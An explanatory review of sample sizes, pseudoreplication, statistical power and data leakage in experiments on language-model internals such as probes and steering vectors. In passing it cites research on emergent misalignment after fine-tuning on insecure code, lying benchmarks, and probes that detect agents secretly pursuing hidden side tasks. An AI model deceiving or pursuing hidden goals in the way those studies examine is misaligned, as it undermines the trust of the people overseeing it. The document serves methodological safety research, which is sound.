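# Sample sizes and underpowered subgroups in experiments on the internals of language models

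## What is being counted in an experiment on model internals

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model has a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, from the activations of the layer below. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) expresses this step as $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $a^{(0)}$ is the input and the last layer gives the output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these computations and how they produce the model's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods, which include probes, steering vectors and circuits.

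A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations. A steering vector is a direction that they add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it refuse a request. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers say produces a behaviour.

Researchers have often paid little attention to how many cases their experiments with these tools rest on. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises the worry of cherry-picking. Work on scoring models' outputs has a similar history. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing such scores, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that many standard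 test sets in language processing are underpowered, meaning too small to detect, with acceptable probability, the differences that papers report on them. Deciding which of several possible numbers is the sample size is usually harder than collecting more data.

### Levels of nesting

In a hypothetical experiment, a team fine-tunes one open model three times, with a different random seed each time, and tests the resulting models on two tasks. For each task, the team writes ten questions and words each one in five ways. It samples 20 outputs per wording from each fine-tuned version and records the activation at one layer for 100 token positions per output. The team could report the size of this dataset as any of seven numbers, from one open model to 600,000 activations.

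| Level | What one instance is | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | one place in a text, with one activation at the chosen layer | 600,000 |
| Generation | one output sampled from the model for a prompt | 6,000 |
| Prompt | one input text | 100 |
| Prompt family | one question in all its wordings | 20 |
| Task | one kind of problem | 2 |
| Training run | one execution of the training procedure | 3 |
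| Model | one network as its developer released it | 1 |

(Strictly, prompts do not sit inside training runs, because every run receives the same 100. Statisticians call such factors crossed. The difference matters for the analysis but not for the counting.)

Data from the same branch of this tree tend to resemble each other. Neighbouring tokens share a context, generations share a prompt, and wordings share a question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect one level up, where questions share a passage. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error that allows for the shared passages was 3.05 times the one that treats all questions as independent, so the variance was about nine times as large (statisticians call this factor the design effect). On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio of standard errors was only 1.10,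 and nobody could have guessed either figure from the layout of the test.

The usual remedy is to treat the whole cluster as the unit sampled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, rather than individual wordings. It also cites Messing's estimate that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

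### The claim fixes the independent unit

Biologists have long argued about this problem, and their terms apply well here. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, imagine a researcher who thinks that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. He can weigh the brains of one male and one female five times each, or the brains of five males and five females once each. Both designs give ten data points, but only the second tests the hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about the sexes and the first design includes only one mouse of each. Lazic and colleagues call this error pseudoreplication. In a random sample of 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring, 46% made the error, 22% replicated correctly, and the rest reported too little to tell. A more sophisticated statistical model cannot fix the two-mouse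 design afterwards, because the data still come from only one mouse of each sex.

The independent unit is what researchers must sample afresh for a result to count as repeated. In the hypothetical experiment, this unit depends on the conclusion the team wants to draw.

If a claim is about a single prompt, such as "given exactly this text, the steered model refuses more often", then each generation is a unit, and a thousand generations give a sample size of a thousand. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, grants that repeated completions in fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's output distribution. But Lin objects to treating a thousand completions as a thousand participants, because they all come from the same parameters and training history.

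A claim about a kind of prompt, such as requests for medical advice, needs a fresh sample of such prompts. If the sample contains several wordings of each request, it is safer to count all the wordings of one request as a single unit. One wording also cannot represent the others. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling the options of a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

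When the claim is about a training recipe ("fine-tuning on this dataset produces this internal direction"), the units are training runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code separately by training step and by seed. At step 180, the three seeds gave 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75%, and the interval around the first was 0.25% to 11.75%. With that much uncertainty within each run, three runs give little information about how much the recipe's results vary from one run to the next.

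A claim about language models in general needs several models. Lazic and colleagues give the example of testing whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice. One strain of each is not enough, however many animals are tested, because any two strains may differ for reasons unrelated to breeding. A comparison of one chat model with one base model has the same weakness, even with ten thousand prompts.

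A larger sample of prompts makes a result more precise, but it does not change the kind of evidence the result provides. Joshi and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from a layer, not that the model uses it. Removing a circuit shows an effect on the prompts tested, but does not show that the behaviour arises only in that circuit.

### Cells, cohorts, subgroups and pooled estimates

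Most experiments have more than one condition, so the total count does not show the count in each condition. In the invented figures below, a team adds a steering vector to two models and counts the prompts on which the answer changes. No prompt appears twice.

| | Arithmetic prompts | Medical prompts | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 63 of 90 (70%) | 135 of 180 (75%) |
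| Model B | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Both models | 77 of 100 (77%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | 143 of 200 (71.5%) |

A cell is one combination of conditions, such as model B on medical prompts, which has ten cases. This experiment has four cells, and would have twelve if the team had tried three steering strengths. A cohort is a set of cases that researchers collected together or that share a property, such as the 100 medical prompts. A subgroup is any part of the sample about which someone makes a separate claim. Model B's 20 prompts are a subgroup if the team claims that the vector "also works in model B". The pooled estimate is the 71.5% in the corner.

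That pooled figure barely depends on model B's results. It would be 67.5% if the vector had changed none of model B's 20 answers and 77.5% if it had changed all of them, so a reader who sees only "about 70% of 200 prompts" cannot tell these cases apart.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, a cell is a pair of one model and one task, so a test on six models and two tasks has twelve cells. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a cell is a combination of training data, fine-tuning method and capacity, all within one family of models. Both uses fit the general definition, but a count of twelve cells means something different in each paper. In medicine, "cohort" usually means a group of people whom researchers follow over time. From here on, the terms have the meanings given under the table.

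Unequal subgroups also arise unplanned. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors that models make in mathematics. Which sign is wrong depends on the model, not the experimenter, and wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs about two to one.

### Interval, power and minimum detectable effect

How many units are enough? The simplest case is one proportion, with one yes-or-no outcome per prompt and independent prompts. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If a share $p$ of $n$ sampled prompts shows the behaviour, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's share and the population's, is

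$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

and the 95% interval is $p \pm 1.96 \times SE$. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. At a true rate of 50%, the interval is roughly plus or minus 22 points with 20 prompts, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts. Model B's 8 out of 20 in the table comes with an interval from about 19% to 61%.

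The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. A result of 0 out of 20 gives a standard error of zero, yet a behaviour with a true rate of 10% would fail to appear in 20 prompts about 12% of the time. A more serious problem is that researchers rarely draw prompts at random from a larger population. They usually write them or fill in templates. The interval accounts only for random sampling variation, so it is better read as a minimum for the uncertainty.

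Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Scientists are usually satisfied with 80%, according to *Statistical power and underpowered statistics* in Statistics Done Wrong. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a design would detect with that power. For one proportion compared with a known baseline of 50%, at a 5% significance threshold, it is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power), or roughly 31 percentage points with 20 prompts, 14 with 100 and 7 with 400.

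An experiment with few prompts can easily miss a large effect. Suppose a model gives a certain answer on half of all prompts of some kind, and an intervention on one layer raises the true rate to 70%. With 20 prompts, the result is significant at the 5% level only if at least 15 or at most 5 of them show the answer. By the binomial distribution, this happens in about 42% of such experiments. The other 58% would find no significant effect, and readers would be wrong to conclude from them that the intervention does nothing. With 100 prompts, the chance of a significant result (the power) is about 98%.

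A well-known case of this mistake comes from road safety. Statistics Done Wrong describes a consultant in Virginia who, in the 1970s, compared accidents at twenty intersections before and after drivers were allowed to turn right on a red light. There were 308 accidents before and 337 after. The difference was not significant, so the consultant concluded that the change had no effect on safety. If the accidents are independent counts, a confidence interval would have shown that the data were compatible with anything from a 6% fall to a 28% rise. Later studies with more data found clear increases.

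The 42% of experiments that reach significance all overestimate the true rate of 70%, because the lowest significant count is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Their average is about 80%, which makes an effect of 20 points look like one of 30. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* finds the same pattern in simulated comparisons of two groups. A true difference of 1.0 appeared as about 1.4 among the significant results when power was 46%, and as about 1.8 when power was 22%. This happens because only the samples that happen to exaggerate the effect pass the threshold. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* treats it as a known fallacy to infer that an effect must be strong because even a small study found it. Loken and Gelman named this fallacy "what does not kill statistical significance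 makes it stronger".

### Cheap prompts, exact repeats, few models

Researchers on model internals can often enlarge a sample more easily than biologists can, because extra prompts take little time to run. *CircuitKIT* reports that one search for a circuit over 256 examples took between 86 and 366 seconds, depending on the model and the task. So a study with 20 prompts often reflects habit more than limits on time or compute. Larger samples are harder to get when the behaviour is rare, the labels need human judgement, or the experiment requires new training runs. Quick runs also make selective reporting easier. Lin warns that researchers can try dozens of prompt formats and settings and report the one that reached significance.

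The second advantage is exact repetition. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention and hold everything else fixed, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient the drug and the placebo at the same time. Differences between prompts then largely cancel. Under Miller's variance formula for paired scores, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance of the difference between them. Pairing makes the comparison more precise for the prompts tested, but it does not increase the number of prompts.

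The field's worst shortage is in the number of models studied. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax. Of the more than 3,000 results in those papers, 30% concern one early model, BERT, and four models account for 62%. These figures are shares of results, not counts of models per paper, and the review covers only syntax. Still, for the purpose of generalising, hundreds of papers can amount to a study of a few networks.

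Whether studying one model is enough depends on what a paper claims. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers the argument that interpretability describes individual systems, as a biographer describes one person. Someone auditing a particular model before release needs facts about that model, so they only need to study that one. But much of the field hopes to find circuits that recur across networks, and Trott argues that the field lacks principles for deciding when a finding in one network should hold in another.

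Trott's own test case is a simple component, the attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token. He traced these heads through training in nine random seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a suite of open models. They emerged at about the same point in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their location in the network varied a good deal, even between seeds of the same size, so a claim that names a particular layer and head would often have failed on another seed. The evidence is narrow, as Trott acknowledges. It covers one suite, one training dataset and a very simple behaviour, and he did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. Still, it suggests that whether a finding generalises depends on which property of the mechanism it describes.

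Results from a handful of models are, on their own, weak statistical evidence about models in general. If an effect appears in all five models of a random sample, the 95% lower limit on the share of models that have it is about 55%. If the sample is a single model, the limit is 5%. A good theory of why the mechanism should arise can justify more confidence. Trott suggests that heads which track earlier tokens are promising candidates because they serve the objective that language models are trained on. Without such a theory, even 55% is generous, because researchers can only open up models that companies and laboratories chose to build and release, and many of these share architectures and training data.

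## Probes: how many labelled examples, and when tokens are not examples

A probe is the simplest tool for studying activations, but it needs enough labelled examples for training and enough others for testing. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an example, because a model computes hundreds of activations for every answer it writes.

### Training and testing a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations at one layer reveal that a sentence is in the past tense. She collects sentences, labels each one as past (1) or present (0), runs the model on them and stores the activation at the last token of each. This activation is a vector $a$ of $D$ numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the label is 1:

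$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the $D$ weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to the labels of the training sentences. This method is called logistic regression, and researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small.

With at most $D+1$ training examples, a linear probe can almost always reproduce any labels, even coin flips, so high accuracy on the training sentences is no evidence that the activations contain the property. For activations of 4,096 numbers, this applies to any labelling of up to 4,097 sentences. The researcher therefore needs a test set that was not used to train the probe. If she also wants to choose the best layer or penalty, she needs a validation set for that choice. When data are scarce, she can use cross-validation, which means splitting the data into, say, five parts (folds), training on four, testing on the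 fifth, and rotating until each part has been the test set once.

The number of training examples affects how accurate a probe becomes, while the number of test examples affects how precisely we can measure that accuracy. If a probe's true accuracy is 80%, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 8 points with 100 independent test examples and 2.5 points with 1,000, however many examples went into training. A probe for tense that was trained on only ten sentences may do badly even if the model represents tense well, and testing it on 100,000 sentences would only measure its poor accuracy more precisely.

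*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested probes for security flaws in Python code on 152 held-out samples. Across five models, the probes reached accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were near chance, at 0.49 to 0.52. With 152 samples, the interval around each probe's accuracy is about plus or minus 7 points. The test set is therefore large enough to show that the probes are more accurate than the models' answers, which they beat by 21 to 28 points, but too small to show which of the five models has the best probe.

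Confidence intervals for probe accuracy often account only for the choice of test examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to 2,000 training and 500 test examples per class and computed 95% intervals by resampling the test examples. Such intervals treat the training data as fixed, so they leave out how much the accuracy would change if the probe were retrained on a new sample. This is a problem for claims about what a layer contains, though not for claims about one trained probe.

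### A calculation from the BERT period

How many examples are enough? In the years when researchers mostly probed BERT and similar small networks for grammar, the size of probing datasets ranged from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000, with little justification for any particular number. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to calculate it. Their method applies to comparisons between two probes, such as a probe on BERT and a probe on GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. It has four steps:

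1. Train and test both probes on a small pilot dataset, and record their accuracies $R_1$ and $R_2$.
2. Take half the gap between them, $\varepsilon = |R_1 - R_2|/2$, as the largest tolerable error.
3. Put $\varepsilon$ into a generalisation bound and solve for the number of training examples.
4. Add validation and test data in a fixed ratio. With the ratio 4:1:1 that they used, the total is 1.5 times the training size.

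The gap is halved because errors of up to half the gap cannot reverse the order of the probes. If the pilot accuracies are 80% and 76% and each is within 2 points of its ideal value, the first probe's ideal accuracy is at least 78% and the second's is at most 78%.

A generalisation bound is a guarantee from learning theory about how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best possible one. The version that Zhu and colleagues used assumes that training picks from a finite number of classifiers, $|\mathcal{F}|$. For accuracy, it guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

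$$|R(\hat f) - R(f_*)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\hat f$ is the classifier that does best on them and $f_*$ is the one that does best on the whole population. Solving for the sample size gives $n = 2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. A gap half as large therefore requires four times as many examples. Zhu and colleagues set $\delta$ to $10^{-8}$, which is very strict but has only a small effect on $n$, because it enters through a logarithm.

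### Counting the classifiers

The formula needs a value for $|\mathcal{F}|$, which Zhu and colleagues miscalculate in their example of InferSent, a sentence encoder with vectors of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on these vectors has 4,097 parameters, and each parameter, stored in 32 bits, can take $2^{32}$ values. Zhu and colleagues multiply the two figures and get $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$ classifiers, or about 18 trillion. With this count, the bound is 0.039 at 65,536 training examples, and a bound of 0.05 needs about 40,000 examples. Both results match the paper's.

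But each parameter can take any of its values independently of the others, so the numbers of values have to be multiplied together. Two parameters already allow $2^{32} \times 2^{32}$ combinations, and 4,097 parameters allow $(2^{32})^{4097}$, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A recalculation with this count gives:

| | Count in the paper | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classifiers | $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$ | $(2^{32})^{4097}$ |
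| Bound at 65,536 training examples | 0.039 | 1.67 |
| Training examples for a bound of 0.05 | about 40,000 | about 73 million |

A bound of 1.67 guarantees nothing, since two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. For BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers, the bound at 65,536 examples is 0.72, and every training size the method recommends for a linear probe grows by a factor of about 356. The publisher's record for the paper by Zhu and colleagues lists no correction.

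This kind of bound is too loose for deciding how much data to collect. The corrected figure is 73 million examples because the bound has to hold for any data and any labels, including the least favourable. Real activations are much easier to work with, so the figure does not mean that probes need that many examples.

### McNemar's test and simulated power

Zhu and colleagues also checked their recommendations in a way that does not involve the bound. They tested both probes on the same sentences and compared the results with McNemar's test. Two probes usually agree on most sentences, and a sentence that both get right (or both get wrong) does nothing to show which probe is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If $b$ sentences are right for the first probe only and $c$ for the second probe only, the statistic is

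$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 3.84. (The paper prints the formula with proportions instead of counts. That version has to be multiplied by the number of test sentences.) Suppose the first probe alone is right on 65 of 1,000 sentences and the second alone on 35. Then $\chi^2 = 30^2/100 = 9$, which is significant. With the same proportions and only 250 sentences, the statistic would be 2.25, which is not.

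They estimated power with a simulation method by Card and colleagues. It repeatedly draws a sample from the test results, computes $\chi^2$ for each sample, and takes the share of samples that give a significant result as the power. They did this for five random seeds of the probe's training and combined the counts.

The data came from SentEval, a suite of tests for sentence encoders. The tasks included telling past from present tense and detecting when two words in a sentence have been swapped. Zhu and colleagues drew subsets with $2^7$, $2^9$, $2^{11}$, $2^{13}$ and $2^{15}$ training sentences per class. A task with two classes had 256 to 65,536 training sentences and 64 to 16,384 test sentences.

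| Comparison | Accuracy gap across subsets | Training size from the bound | Test size with 80% power (training size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT against a damaged BERT, swapped words | 8.8 to 14.9 points | 17,331 to 49,647 | 256 (1,024) |
| BERT against GloVe, tense | 0.9 to 4.9 points | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 4,096 (16,384) |
| Linear probe against a small neural network, sentence length | 2.5 to 4.9 points | 40,001 to 148,437 | 3,072 (12,288) |
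| Linear probe against a small neural network, swapped words | 0.7 to 2.2 points | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | not reached at 16,384 (65,536) |

(The recommendations for sentence length fit the formula only if the whole gap went into it, not half. With half the gap they would be about four times as large.)

The error in the bound doesn't affect the power results, because they come from the probes' actual successes and failures. As expected, smaller differences needed more test sentences. A few hundred were enough for a large difference, like the one between BERT and a copy fine-tuned on scrambled text, but a difference of a few points needed several thousand. The researchers also added random noise to GloVe's vectors and tried to distinguish the noisy version from the original. They needed 1,024 test sentences when the noise variance was 0.1 and as many as 16,384 when it was 0.03.

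These results only weakly support the recommendations. Zhu and colleagues report that the recommended sizes always gave a power above 0.8, but for BERT against GloVe those sizes were 10 to 280 times larger than the training size that was already sufficient. Almost any rule that requires a very large dataset would have passed this check. The recommendations were also unstable, differing by a factor of 29 for the same comparison depending on which subset served as the pilot. A pilot with 64 test sentences measures an accuracy near 80% to within about 10 points either way, so it can hardly estimate a gap of 3 points.

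The last column of the table is harder to interpret because the ratio of training to test data was fixed, so the step from 1,024 to 4,096 test sentences also quadrupled the training data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether BERT and GloVe became distinguishable because the probes improved or because the test became more precise.

The researchers concluded that the linear probe and the small network did not really differ on swapped words. With 16,384 test sentences, a non-significant result does make a large difference unlikely. But the researchers inferred that there was no difference because they found no significant one, as the Virginia consultant did about right turns on red.

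### Accuracy by training size in recent work

Researchers can also measure the effect of training size directly by plotting a learning curve, which shows the probe's accuracy on a fixed test set as it is trained on more and more of the data. Most recent papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

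*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives a full set of curves for probes trained on between 90 and 900 labelled examples:

| Training examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.813 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| 225 | 0.872 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.908 |
| 450 | 0.880 | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
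| 675 | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| 900 | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.936 |

Ninety examples were enough for an AUROC above 0.81 in every model, even though the activations have far more than ninety dimensions. Going from 450 to 900 examples added only 0.01 to 0.02. A hundred examples would have been plenty to show whether there was any signal.

Comparing models at 90 examples would have been misleading. At that size the probe on Llama-3.3-70B trails the one on Qwen3-4B by 0.068, and a reader might conclude that the larger model represents the property less clearly. At 900 examples the difference is 0.012, and the best model changes from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B. Measuring differences this small also requires a large test set. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.93 measured on 100 positive and 100 negative examples has a confidence interval of about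 plus or minus 0.04, which is more than the gain from doubling the training data.

When the property is rare, the number of positive examples limits how well a probe can be trained. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares adding equally few negatives with adding many. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on a set of spam emails and 0.055 on MASK, a benchmark for lying. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These averages cover only the five probes with the highest AUROC. On spam text messages, which the probes had not been trained on, the change was close to zero in both ranges, and recall (the share of positives that the probe catches) fell slightly. So extra negatives can partly make up for missing positives, as long as the data the probe is used on resembles its training data.

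Some probes need more data than others. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the attention and softmax probes, which combine all the tokens of a text and learn which ones to weight most, required a minimum amount of training data before they reached their best average AUROC.

In *Telling FIBS*, which has the largest recent dataset for probes, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained falsehood probes on 3,000 to 152,980 conversations and tested them on agents that pursued a hidden side task. Unlike in the tool-calling curves, performance was still improving at the full size. This is likely because the training data, mostly constructed dialogues from 28 families of sources, differed so much from the test data, which were long agent runs with tools. More conversations may help in this case because they add variety, which matters less when test examples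 resemble the training examples.

For each training set size below the maximum, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on ten random selections of conversations. Their intervals combine both the variation between selections and the variation from resampling the test runs, which they resampled as whole runs instead of individual steps. The runs came from only 14 scenarios, so the curve is less certain as a prediction for a new scenario.

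### Choosing a probe with little data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied scarce data more systematically in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, out of many thousands, that often have recognisable meanings. Probes on these features might need fewer examples than probes on raw activations. The researchers tested this on 113 datasets with 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024. Test sets had at least 100 examples and averaged 1,945. Access to sparse-autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance over ordinary methods at any training size.

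They meant to pick the best method by its validation score, but at the smallest sample sizes most methods had a perfect score, so a tie-breaking rule made the choice. A validation score of 1.0 from a handful of examples carries almost no information, and any probe experiment with so few examples can have the same problem.

The number of datasets mattered too. An earlier report had found a slight advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found an advantage on 2.2% of their datasets and suggest that the earlier dataset may have been one of this kind. The dataset is the independent unit for a claim that one probing method generally beats another, so the earlier report had a sample size of one.

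Trying many layers or settings on few examples also inflates the best score. Suppose the activations contain nothing useful and a researcher tests a probe at each of 32 layers on 20 validation examples. If the layers' scores were independent, the best would be at least 15 out of 20 about half the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) allows for this in its learning curves by comparing the probes with 0.71, its estimate of what selection alone produces, rather than with 0.5. Against that baseline, a probe with a simple closed formula had no advantage at small sample sizes, contrary to the study's hypothesis.

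### When tokens are not examples

All these counts assume that each example comes from a separate text. Each token has its own activation, so using every token gives more examples, but tokens from the same text don't meet this assumption.

One researcher used a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, to demonstrate the danger of treating tokens as separate examples. The model answered 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and he stored the layer-10 activation at every token of its responses, which gave more than 10,000 vectors. He then trained a logistic regression to identify which response each vector came from. Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, it was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. He suspected an error because the accuracy was so high, but a random forest, a different type of classifier, still reached 65%.

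The classifier could do this because tokens from the same response share a topic, vocabulary and context, so their activations share features. Random cross-validation assigns each token to a fold separately. With about 200 tokens per response, each test token has about 160 tokens from its own response in the training set, including immediate neighbours.

This flaw is serious for a probe with a real purpose. For example, a probe might be meant to predict from the activations whether the model's final answer will be wrong. Each response has only one final answer, so all its tokens have the same label. The probe can then score well by identifying which response a token came from and using the label learned for that response. Even if the labels were assigned to responses by coin flip, a probe that identifies the source of 90% of tokens and guesses on the rest would be right about 95% of the time.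 This is called leakage, because information about the test labels has reached the probe through the training set.

Grouped cross-validation prevents a probe from scoring well by memorizing the label of each response. The researcher assigns whole responses to folds, so that all tokens of a response stay together. With 50 responses and five folds, she trains the probe on the tokens of 40 responses, tests it on the tokens of the other ten, and repeats this until every fold has been tested. No response is in both the training and test sets, so if the labels are assigned by coin flip, the probe's expected accuracy drops to 50%.

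Grouping makes the test fair, but the experiment still has only 50 responses. For a property with one value per response, an accuracy of 70% would have an interval of roughly plus or minus 13 points, however long the responses are. (How much information several measurements from one source add depends on their intraclass correlation, which a later section explains for repeated generations.) Grouping also does not stop the probe from fitting peculiarities of the 40 training responses, and extra tokens from those responses can make this worse. The simplest remedy is to keep one activation per response, or the average over its tokens.

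### Leakage through pairs and duplicates

The same problem arises when researchers build several rows of data from one example, and it can raise or lower the score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) documents both effects in the first version of its experiment, which used pairs of replies where people had preferred one to the other.

One probe, with a reported accuracy of 84.5%, classified the difference between the two replies' activations. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference $+\Delta$ with one label and $-\Delta$ with the opposite label. A random split often put one row in the training set and the other in the test set. A linear probe that has learned to give $+\Delta$ a positive score also gives $-\Delta$ a negative one, so it gets the second row right without learning anything about preferences.

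A second probe judged single replies, which came in pairs from the same conversation with opposite labels. For 74% of the test replies, the partner was in the training set. The two replies had similar activations because they shared a conversation, and the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label. It was right only 21.75% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a similar case in question-answering data that contained each example twice, with and without a conflict between the supplied text and the model's memory. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when a random split separated the two versions and 0.56 when both stayed on the same side of the split. A researcher who used the first kind of score to choose a layer would be comparing how well layers identify the example rather than how well they reveal the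 conflict.

A faulty score near 1.0 is harder to notice than one far below chance because it looks like success. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) recognised the problem only because such a score appeared in a control condition that should have contained nothing to detect. Short or formulaic responses had produced identical or nearly identical activations, and ordinary cross-validation had spread these copies over several folds. Keeping each group of copies in a single fold removed the leak.

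Grouping does not always change the result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected corrupted reasoning traces, several of which derived from the same base problem. Keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five models, and in three of them the grouped figure was slightly higher. The signal was strong enough that the probes did not rely on features of particular problems, but establishing this required running the grouped version, which requires no new data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* recommends splitting by the unit that generated the rows, then checking that no unit appears on both sides.

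### Twenty responses, not 100,000 matrix elements

Correlations require the same care as classifiers. The researcher behind the token demonstration also worked on a study of how sentences in a model's reasoning influence each other. For each of 20 responses, the team computed two matrices of sentence-to-sentence influence, one based on changes in the model's token probabilities and the other on the readable text. Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 elements. The team hypothesized that the two matrices would be correlated.

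Pooling all elements into one correlation would have treated them as more than 100,000 independent observations. Suppose, as an invented example, that the matrices are positively related in 11 responses and negatively in 9, with 10,000 elements in each. Counted by response, this is no evidence of an overall relationship, because a fair coin flipped 20 times gives a split at least that uneven about 82% of the time. If every element counted as a separate observation, the split would be 110,000 to 90,000, which is 45 standard errors from even. Pooling can also create a correlation from differences between responses, for example if some responses have higher values throughout both matrices.

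The team instead computed one correlation per response, averaged the 20 results, and reported that 18 of them were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000. So 20 independent cases were enough to establish the direction of the effect, but not to show how common it is. The 95% interval for the share of such responses with a positive correlation runs from about 68% to 99%.

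## Steering vectors: enough pairs for the direction, enough prompts for the effect

Steering changes activations, whereas a probe only reads them, so a steering experiment needs two samples. Researchers use one set of examples to estimate the direction and another set of prompts to measure the effect of adding it. Extra data in one sample can't make up for a shortage in the other.

### From paired activations to a vector

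The most common way of finding a direction is contrastive activation addition. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, applied it to 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. One dataset concerns a preference for quick rewards, and a typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researcher runs the model on this question twice, once with the impatient answer attached and once with the patient one. Both times she records the activation at the answer token in one layer. Subtracting the patient activation from the impatient one gives a difference $d_i$, in which most of what the two texts share cancels out. The steering vector is the mean of these differences over $n$ pairs:

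$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

To steer the model, she adds $\lambda s$ to the activations of the same layer while the model generates its answer, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. She then measures the effect on new prompts with no answer attached. Braun used 250 pairs to compute the vector and 500 prompts to measure the effect by default.

### How close the estimate comes to the true direction

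We can write each difference as $d_i = \mu + e_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all pairs and $e_i$ is specific to one question. The common part $\mu$ is the average difference over all the pairs that the researcher could have written in the same way. Its direction is the "true" direction only in the sense that this kind of question would give it with unlimited data. It may not be how the model represents impatience in general.

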